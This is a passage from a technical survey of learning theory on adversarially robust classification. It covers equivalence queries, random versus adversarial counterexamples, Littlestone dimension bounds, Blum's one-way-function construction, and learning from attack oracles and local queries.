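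Głuch and Urbanke discuss the attacker that repeats itself in the first version, where they call a restricted adversary a "strong adversary". A defender can easily learn to treat the repeated input as suspicious. The attacker may then add small random changes, the defender may block a wider range of inputs, and so on. They argue that this contest ends with an attacker that draws from D restricted to the mistakes of f, so its inputs have nothing in common except that f gets them wrong. They also suggest that practical attacks must be close to this ideal, because researchers have found them so hard to defend against. But those attacks may still have a pattern that nobody has found a way to use for a defence.

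They hope to use the second case to detect attacks. If one could prove that the attacker's distribution differs from that of random counterexamples by at least some fixed amount, a defender might be able to train a distinguisher, a program that tells attacks from ordinary mistakes. The corollary shows only that the two distributions are not identical. A distinguisher would need a difference large enough to detect from a reasonable number of inputs, and neither version of the paper proves that one exists.

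The first case offers limited protection as well, because ε is the ordinary error. For conjunctions of 20 bits, an ordinary error of one in a million can mean a robust error of 59% against an adversary that flips ten bits. The learner would have to use an ε small enough to keep the robust error low, and how small depends on what the adversary can do.

The game also requires unusual cooperation from the attacker. In ordinary adversarial training, the learner shows its current best classifier at each step. Here it must also show the spoiled copies, and it relies on random counterexamples to them. Głuch and Urbanke give this as one reason their scheme falls short of a classifier that keeps improving under attack, and they state that their result does not yield a provable defence in real-world settings.

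### Training on mistakes that look like data

Głuch and Urbanke also offer their theorem as an explanation for an experimental result in Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). At the time, researchers disagreed about whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and others had constructed an example in which it can't. Stutz and colleagues objected that the adversary in that example may change the true label of an input, and proposed distinguishing two kinds of attack.

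Their distinction is whether an attack stays on the data manifold, the comparatively small set of images that the data source can produce. In a set of handwritten letters, for instance, certain background pixels always have the same value. Changing those pixels produces an image that the source never would, so the image has probability zero under D and is off the manifold. An on-manifold attack changes something that varies naturally, such as the slant or thickness of a letter, and leaves the letter's true label the same.

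To measure the difference, Stutz and colleagues built a data set called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, rotations, shears and changes of size. Because they wrote the program that generates these images, they knew the manifold exactly. They also used handwritten characters (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of faces (CelebA). For each class in these three data sets, they trained a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image.

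An ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An on-manifold attack could change each number in the latent code by up to 0.3, from which the generative model produced the altered image. The classifiers were small convolutional networks trained on between 250 and 40,000 images, five for each training-set size.

On FONTS, the point on the manifold nearest to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original image, so these attacks move almost straight off the manifold. This is evidence against the suggestion that practical attackers are close to restricted adversaries, because a random counterexample always comes from D, and these adversarial examples have probability zero under D.

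Networks with a lower test error were also harder to fool with on-manifold attacks, whereas their resistance to ordinary attacks hardly changed with the number of training images unless they were trained adversarially. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply test errors. When they trained networks on these examples, the test error on FONTS fell markedly, especially when there were few training images. The improvement was still significant on EMNIST but smaller on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the generative models imitated the data less well. By contrast, networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the accuracy of normal training.

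Głuch and Urbanke repeated the Fashion-MNIST experiment with the original code. On-manifold training gave lower test error than normal training and ordinary adversarial training for most training-set sizes, and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell faster as the number of images grew. They consider this consistent with the theorem, with the on-manifold attacker supplying the counterexamples.

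The match is loose because the attacker in the experiment starts from a training image and looks for a mistake close to it. It therefore tends to find mistakes near the training data and can miss others, while a random counterexample may come from anywhere in the error region. Głuch and Urbanke assume that the two distributions of mistakes are not too different in many applications, and they leave a proof for the experimental setting as an open problem. The networks in the experiment are also single classifiers, without a clipped vote or spoiled copies.

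The attacker also has knowledge that normal training lacks. On FONTS it uses the program that generated the data, so part of the improvement could come from that knowledge rather than from the choice of mistakes. A comparison by Stutz and colleagues helps separate the two. They trained some networks on randomly shifted, rotated, sheared and rescaled images, and others on images to which an attacker had applied the most harmful changes of the same kinds. The second group did better, including on Fashion-MNIST, although both used the same knowledge about the data. This supports the general idea that mistakes are more useful for training than random inputs.

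The Fashion-MNIST experiment can't confirm an exponential gap. The dataset has 10,000 test images, so the smallest nonzero error rate a test can show is 10⁻⁴, but the 2021 bound is smaller than d/ε only at error rates below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

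## Counterexamples chosen by an adversary

In Angluin's original equivalence queries, an adversary may return the counterexample that helps the learner least. For a threshold, that is a point right next to the learner's current guess. It shows the learner which side of the guess the target is on, but not how far away it is.

A learner that knows the distribution D can counter the adversary by bisection. When D is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the learner proposes the midpoint of the range of thresholds still possible, and 19 counterexamples bring the error below 10⁻⁶. If the learner doesn't know D, it can't tell where to bisect, because after any number of counterexamples a small range of possible thresholds remains, and all of D's probability may lie inside it.

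Unlabelled random inputs solve this problem. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 1%, about 5.3 million are enough. The learner bisects the sorted list of inputs, and after at most 22 counterexamples it has a threshold that labels every input in the list correctly. It needs few labels, but the number of inputs it must collect is still proportional to 1/ε.

### How many mistakes an adversary can force

Suppose the target is one of eight thresholds, at positions 1 to 8. An adversary asks the learner to label point 4, then point 2 or 6, and then an odd-numbered point next to the second. The adversary declares each answer wrong. Whatever the learner answers, some threshold fits the three correct labels, so the adversary can force three mistakes.

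The adversary's questions form a binary tree of depth 3 in which every path fits some hypothesis. The Littlestone dimension L of a class is the depth of the deepest such tree. For thresholds at N positions, L is log₂ N, rounded down, although the VC dimension is 1. With a million positions, L is 19, and for thresholds on the real line it is infinite.

A learner can make at most L mistakes by using Nick Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm. For each input x, the algorithm splits the remaining hypotheses into those that output 0 on x and those that output 1, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the set being split, so every mistake leaves a set of lower dimension. A learner with equivalence queries can submit the predictions for all inputs as one classifier, and each counterexample then counts as a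 mistake. The learner therefore finds the target after at most L counterexamples.

### Proposals from inside the class

The standard optimal algorithm may submit a classifier outside the class. A proper learner, which may only propose members of the class, can need far more counterexamples. One example is a class of N singletons, functions that output 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. When the learner proposes the singleton at point a, the adversary can return a itself, with label 0. This rules out only that singleton, so the adversary can force N − 1 counterexamples, even though L is 1. An improper learner can propose the constant 0, and the only possible counterexample is then the target's own point, which identifies the target.

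Random counterexamples help a proper learner too. A wrong singleton and the target disagree at exactly two points, so a uniformly random counterexample reveals the target half of the time. Angluin and Dohrn (2017) generalized this in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*. For a class of N hypotheses, a proper learner needs on the order of N queries in the worst case, but at most log₂ N on average if the counterexamples are random. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* replaces log₂ N with 2L, which can be much smaller. It also cites Angluin and Dohrn's result that the VC dimension is a lower bound on the expected number of queries but not an upper bound.

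Braverman and colleagues give several reasons for requiring a learner to be proper. For example, developers usually update a model by changing its parameters within a fixed architecture, and a vote among many models is slower to run. A vote can also produce an answer that makes no sense. Suppose a learner has to find a ranking of A, B and C, and three rankings are still possible: ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three place A before B, two place B before C, and two place C before A, so the majority vote isn't a ranking.

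Their main result covers far more than random counterexamples. They call a rule for choosing counterexamples symmetric if swapping the proposal and the target doesn't change which counterexample it returns (or, for a randomized rule, the probability of returning each one). Returning a random point of disagreement is symmetric, and so is returning the first one in some fixed order, such as simplest first. The hostile strategy for singletons is not symmetric, because it always returns the proposal's point rather than the target's.

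For every finite class and every symmetric rule, a proper learner that knows the rule can find the target with O(L) queries on average. Every class also has a symmetric rule under which any learner needs on the order of L queries.

The proof of the upper bound treats each round as a game. The learner picks a proposal h, and the adversary picks a target c that fits all the answers so far. The adversary wins the round if the counterexample leaves a list of hypotheses that still has dimension L. At any point x where h and c differ, the hypotheses that agree with h and those that agree with c can't both have dimension L. Since the rule for choosing counterexamples is symmetric, it returns x with the same probability whether h or c is the target. So if the adversary wins with probability p when h is the proposal and c is the target, it wins with probability at most 1 − p when the two are swapped.

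Suppose the adversary draws its target from a distribution that the learner knows. The learner can draw its proposal from the same distribution, and the adversary then wins at most half of the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner has a single randomized strategy that does this well against every target. The dimension therefore falls with probability at least 1/2 in each round, and 2L counterexamples are enough on average.

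Braverman and colleagues use the tree of questions for the lower bound. Each hypothesis follows a path down the tree, and the rule returns the input at the node where the paths of the proposal and the target separate. If the target's path is random, it separates from the proposal's path at the first node half the time, at the second a quarter of the time, and so on. Each counterexample therefore reveals two levels on average, so the learner needs about L/2 counterexamples.

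The following table gives the number of counterexamples that is enough in each case:

| Counterexamples | Learner may propose | A million thresholds | A million singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by an adversary | Any classifier | 19 | 1 |
| Chosen by an adversary | Members of the class | 19 | 999,999 |
| Chosen by a symmetric rule | Members of the class | 19 | 2 on average |

Thresholds need no help from symmetry, since the midpoint of the remaining thresholds is itself a threshold.

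Braverman and colleagues also consider users who flag a wrong answer without giving the right one. With two labels this makes no difference, because the right answer must be the other label. With k labels, the average number of queries rises to O(L·k·log k), and for some classes no learner can do better.

### Finding the target and reaching a small error

None of these bounds contains ε. They depend on L, while the 2021 bound of Głuch and Urbanke depends only on the VC dimension d. The bounds differ because the 2021 learner may submit any classifier and only has to reduce its error to ε, whereas the learner of Braverman and colleagues has to find the target itself, proposing only classifiers from the class. For a threshold on the real line, random counterexamples quickly make the error tiny, but no finite number of them is guaranteed to find the exact threshold.

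The two kinds of bound are closer for finite domains. If D is uniform on N points, a learner has found the target once its error is below 1/N. At that error, for thresholds at a million positions, d·log₂(1/ε) is about 20 and L is 19.

More generally, by Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d contains at most about N^d different functions on N inputs. The halving algorithm submits the majority vote of all functions that are still possible, so each counterexample rules out at least half of them. It therefore needs at most about d·log₂ N counterexamples, and L is also at most about d·log₂ N. Bounds based on d have a separate factor of log(1/ε), which is in effect part of L.

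For 100-bit strings and d = 10, this gives about 1,000 counterexamples. These are enough to classify all 10³⁰ strings correctly, even if an adversary chooses every counterexample and D is unknown. If only queries are counted, a learner on n-bit strings can therefore meet the strict standard against the worst possible counterexamples. But the halving algorithm has to consult every hypothesis that is still possible, which can take exponential time.

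### A sequence that is easy to compute in one direction

If one-way functions exist, then for some classes no polynomial-time algorithm can replace the halving algorithm. Under this assumption, Blum (1994), in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, constructs a class that is PAC-learnable in polynomial time, but for which no polynomial-time learner can keep its mistakes to a polynomial number when an adversary chooses the order of the examples.

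The construction uses a pseudorandom generator that turns k random bits into 2k bits. The root of a binary tree holds a secret k-bit seed. The generator expands the seed, and the left half of the output goes to the left child and the right half to the right child. Repeating this for k levels produces 2^k leaves, numbered from left to right, each with its own k-bit string. The last bit of that string is the leaf's label, so each seed defines one target function.

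The input for a leaf contains the leaf's number and, for each left turn on the path from the root to the leaf, the string at the right child that the path passed by. It doesn't contain the leaf's own string. With k = 3, for example, the path to leaf 010 goes left, right and left. Its input contains the string at the root's right child, which lies above leaves 100 to 111, and the string at leaf 011. From these two strings anyone can compute the labels of all five leaves to the right of 010. But no fast algorithm can predict the label of 010, or of any leaf further left, noticeably better than a coin flip.

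A learner with random examples takes the positive example with the lowest leaf number. It computes the labels of all leaves to the right of that example and outputs 0 for all leaves to the left. It errs only on positive leaves further left than any it has seen. As with the rectangle in the first section, these errors lie in a margin, and ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough to bring the margin's probability below ε. For ε = δ = 1%, that is 461 examples.

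An adversary can instead present the leaves from right to left. Each input then lets the learner compute labels it has already seen, but the new label looks like a coin flip. The learner is wrong about half the time, and the adversary has 2^k leaves, too many to use up in polynomial time. It doesn't help the learner to ask for the labels of inputs it chooses, because it can't construct the inputs for leaves further to the left.

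Cryptographers already had sequences that are easy to compute in only one direction, but they only knew how to move along them one step at a time. Even a learner with random examples would have failed on such a sequence, because with k = 100, neighboring leaves in a random sample of 461 are about 2⁹¹ steps apart on average. In Blum's tree, the learner can jump from one leaf to any leaf on its right with on the order of k² uses of the generator, or about 10,000.

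The difficulty is entirely computational. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ seeds for k = 100, so the halving algorithm would make at most 100 mistakes.

Equivalence queries give the same result, because the adversary can always return the rightmost leaf that the learner's classifier gets wrong. After polynomially many counterexamples, almost all leaves lie to the left of those the learner has seen, and the learner's error on a random leaf is still about 1/2. If the counterexamples were random, a polynomial-time learner could reach an error of 10⁻¹² or less, because Bshouty and Gavinsky's result covers every class PAC-learnable in polynomial time.

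### Learning from attacks when the perturbations are unknown

In robust learning, counterexamples often come from a program that searches for harmful perturbations of the training examples. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study a learner that doesn't know the perturbation map U and has to rely on such a program. They call the ideal form of this program a perfect attack oracle, which is the same as the mistake oracle from the section on training calls.

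Their simplest learner passes harmful perturbations on to an online learner, such as the standard optimal algorithm, as in the earlier method for mistake oracles. But it goes through the training set again and again until the oracle finds no more of them. Every pass except the last contains at least one mistake, so there are at most L + 1 passes. The final classifier makes no robust errors on the training set, which is what RERM achieves when U is known. The number of examples is

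O( (L + log(1/δ))/ε ),

and the number of oracle calls is about L times as large. For a million thresholds and ε = 10⁻⁶, leaving out constants and δ, that is 19 million examples and about 360 million calls.

A more elaborate learner in the same paper uses a number of examples that depends only on d and the dual VC dimension d*, but its number of oracle calls is exponential in both. Montasser points out that his 2026 bagging result lowers the number of calls to a polynomial in d and d*, multiplied by L. Bagging needs fewer calls because it trains far fewer classifiers. To reach a fixed error such as 1/3, it trains on the order of d* classifiers, each on about d examples. Training each classifier takes repeated passes through its examples and about d·L calls, so the total is of order d·d*·L. With d = d* = 10 and L = 100, that is about 10,000 calls, compared with more than 2^10,000 under the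 earlier bound.

The 2021 learner uses boosting to get from a fixed error to a small ε, and it has to check every training example with the oracle. The number of oracle calls therefore still contains a term proportional to 1/ε.

The dependence on L is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the data contain just two inputs, one positive and one negative. The adversary can turn the positive input into any point from position t upwards and the negative one into any point below t, but the learner doesn't know t. Only the threshold at t labels all these points correctly, and any other classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2 if the two inputs are equally likely. More training data doesn't help, since the learner already knows both inputs. It has to find t by calling the oracle, and the oracle may choose its answers to reveal as little as possible.

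For N thresholds, Montasser and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least ½·log₂(N − 1) calls, or ten for a million thresholds. For thresholds on the real line, no finite number of calls is always enough. They conclude that a class is learnable with a perfect attack oracle and an unknown U exactly when L is finite. If the learner knows U, a finite VC dimension is enough.

In an intermediate case, the learner knows only that U belongs to a certain family of perturbation maps. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (2023) gives the first positive results of this kind for classes with infinite Littlestone dimension.

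### Counting successful attacks

A perfect attack oracle is usually too hard to compute, and the attack programs used in practice can miss harmful perturbations. Montasser and colleagues therefore also consider a deployed classifier that faces a real attacker. The attacker receives random examples and perturbs them. After each successful attack, the learner finds out the true label and updates the classifier.

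If the learner uses the standard optimal algorithm, at most L attacks ever succeed. This holds for every attacker, distribution and perturbation map, provided some hypothesis in the class withstands the attacks. With a million thresholds, an attacker can succeed at most 19 times, and some succeed at least ten times.

The guarantee here is stronger than in the game of Głuch and Urbanke, which required the attacker to return true random counterexamples, because here the attacker can choose them freely. However, the bound is useless when L is infinite, and Blum's class shows that the standard optimal algorithm can't always run in polynomial time if one-way functions exist. The attacker also chooses when to attack, so the learner never knows whether the last successful attack has already happened.

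To finish training before release, a developer can run the attack program and release the first classifier that survives enough attempts in a row. A classifier that the program defeats with probability above ε survives ln(L/δ)/ε attempts with probability at most δ/L. Since the learner goes through at most L + 1 classifiers, O(L·log(L/δ)/ε) attempts are enough in total. For L = 19, ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 1%, that is about 140 million attempts if the constant is 1. The number of successful attacks during training is still at most 19, and the learner needs the other attempts only to confirm that its classifier is good enough.

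This guarantee holds only against the attack program used in training, and only if that program doesn't change. A better attack may defeat the released classifier much more often.

### Queries near the training examples

With exact-in-the-ball robustness, the learner needs counterexamples labelled by the target, because a perturbation can change the true label. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) introduces local equivalence queries to provide them. The learner submits a classifier and one of its training examples. The oracle either confirms that the classifier agrees with the target at every point within distance λ of the example, or returns one where they differ.

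If λ is smaller than the adversary's budget ρ, these queries may be useless. Suppose the adversary can flip ten bits, the queries reach only nine, and every input is the string of all zeros. The target is the AND of either the first ten or the first eleven bits. Both functions output 0 on every string within nine flips of the input, so no query can distinguish them. But the adversary can set the first ten bits to 1, and the two functions disagree on the resulting string. Any classifier therefore fails on every input for one of the two targets. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, and to many others.

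When λ equals ρ, conjunctions become learnable under every distribution, which was impossible with random examples alone even if the adversary could flip only one bit. The learner again uses the elimination algorithm, starting with the AND of all n bits and all their negations. Its hypothesis never outputs 1 where the target outputs 0, so each counterexample must be a positive string that the hypothesis labels 0, and it lets the learner remove at least one more term. Later removals can't introduce errors near a training example that the oracle has already confirmed, so the learner never has to recheck that example.

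With m training examples, this takes at most m + 2n queries. For n = 100 and a robust error of 1% with 99% confidence, about 11,450 examples and 11,650 queries are enough for any ρ. Uniformly random examples hardly ever satisfy a conjunction of 20 bits, but an oracle that searches within ten bit flips can find a positive string near most of them.

At most 200 of these queries return a counterexample, even if ε is 10⁻¹². The number of training examples still grows in proportion to 1/ε, because the learner has to find out where the attacks may start.

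For other classes, the standard optimal algorithm needs at most L queries per training example, not counting queries that confirm a correct classifier. Gourdeau later proved lower bounds that are linear in a restricted version of L, in which all potential counterexamples lie in a certain region. For many classes, these lower bounds match the upper bounds up to a constant factor.

Counterexamples are necessary because labels of single points near the training data can be much less useful. Gourdeau illustrates this with singletons, functions that label exactly one string positive. When n = 100, about 1.9 × 10¹³ strings lie within ten flips of a training example, so asking for the label of one string at a time will almost never find the positive one. A local equivalence query for the constant 0 returns that string immediately if it lies within that distance. For parity functions, however, both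 kinds of query are equally powerful.

Half-spaces and thresholds with real-valued inputs remain a problem because their L is infinite. But to force each additional mistake on a threshold, the adversary has to specify its counterexample to one more binary digit. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore limit the adversary's precision by letting it return a point z only if the classifier and the target disagree at z and are both constant within distance τ of it.

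For thresholds on an interval of length B, such an adversary can force at most log₂(B/τ) − 1 mistakes, rounded down, which is 18 when B = 1 and τ = 10⁻⁶. For half-spaces, Gourdeau and colleagues use the perceptron algorithm, which makes at most B²/τ² mistakes, where B is now the maximum length of an input. With the same values, this bound is 10¹² mistakes per training example.

The bound for thresholds is logarithmic in 1/τ, so it grows with the number of digits in an attack, but the bound for half-spaces grows with 1/τ². A different algorithm may do better for half-spaces. Under the perturbation-map definition, Montasser and others have a method based on the ellipsoid algorithm, and the number of oracle calls it makes depends on the number of bits.

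Limited precision can also make the guarantee vacuous. For parity functions, no region around a string has a constant label, so an adversary with τ = 1 is not allowed to return any counterexample. The learner must then learn as it would without an adversary.
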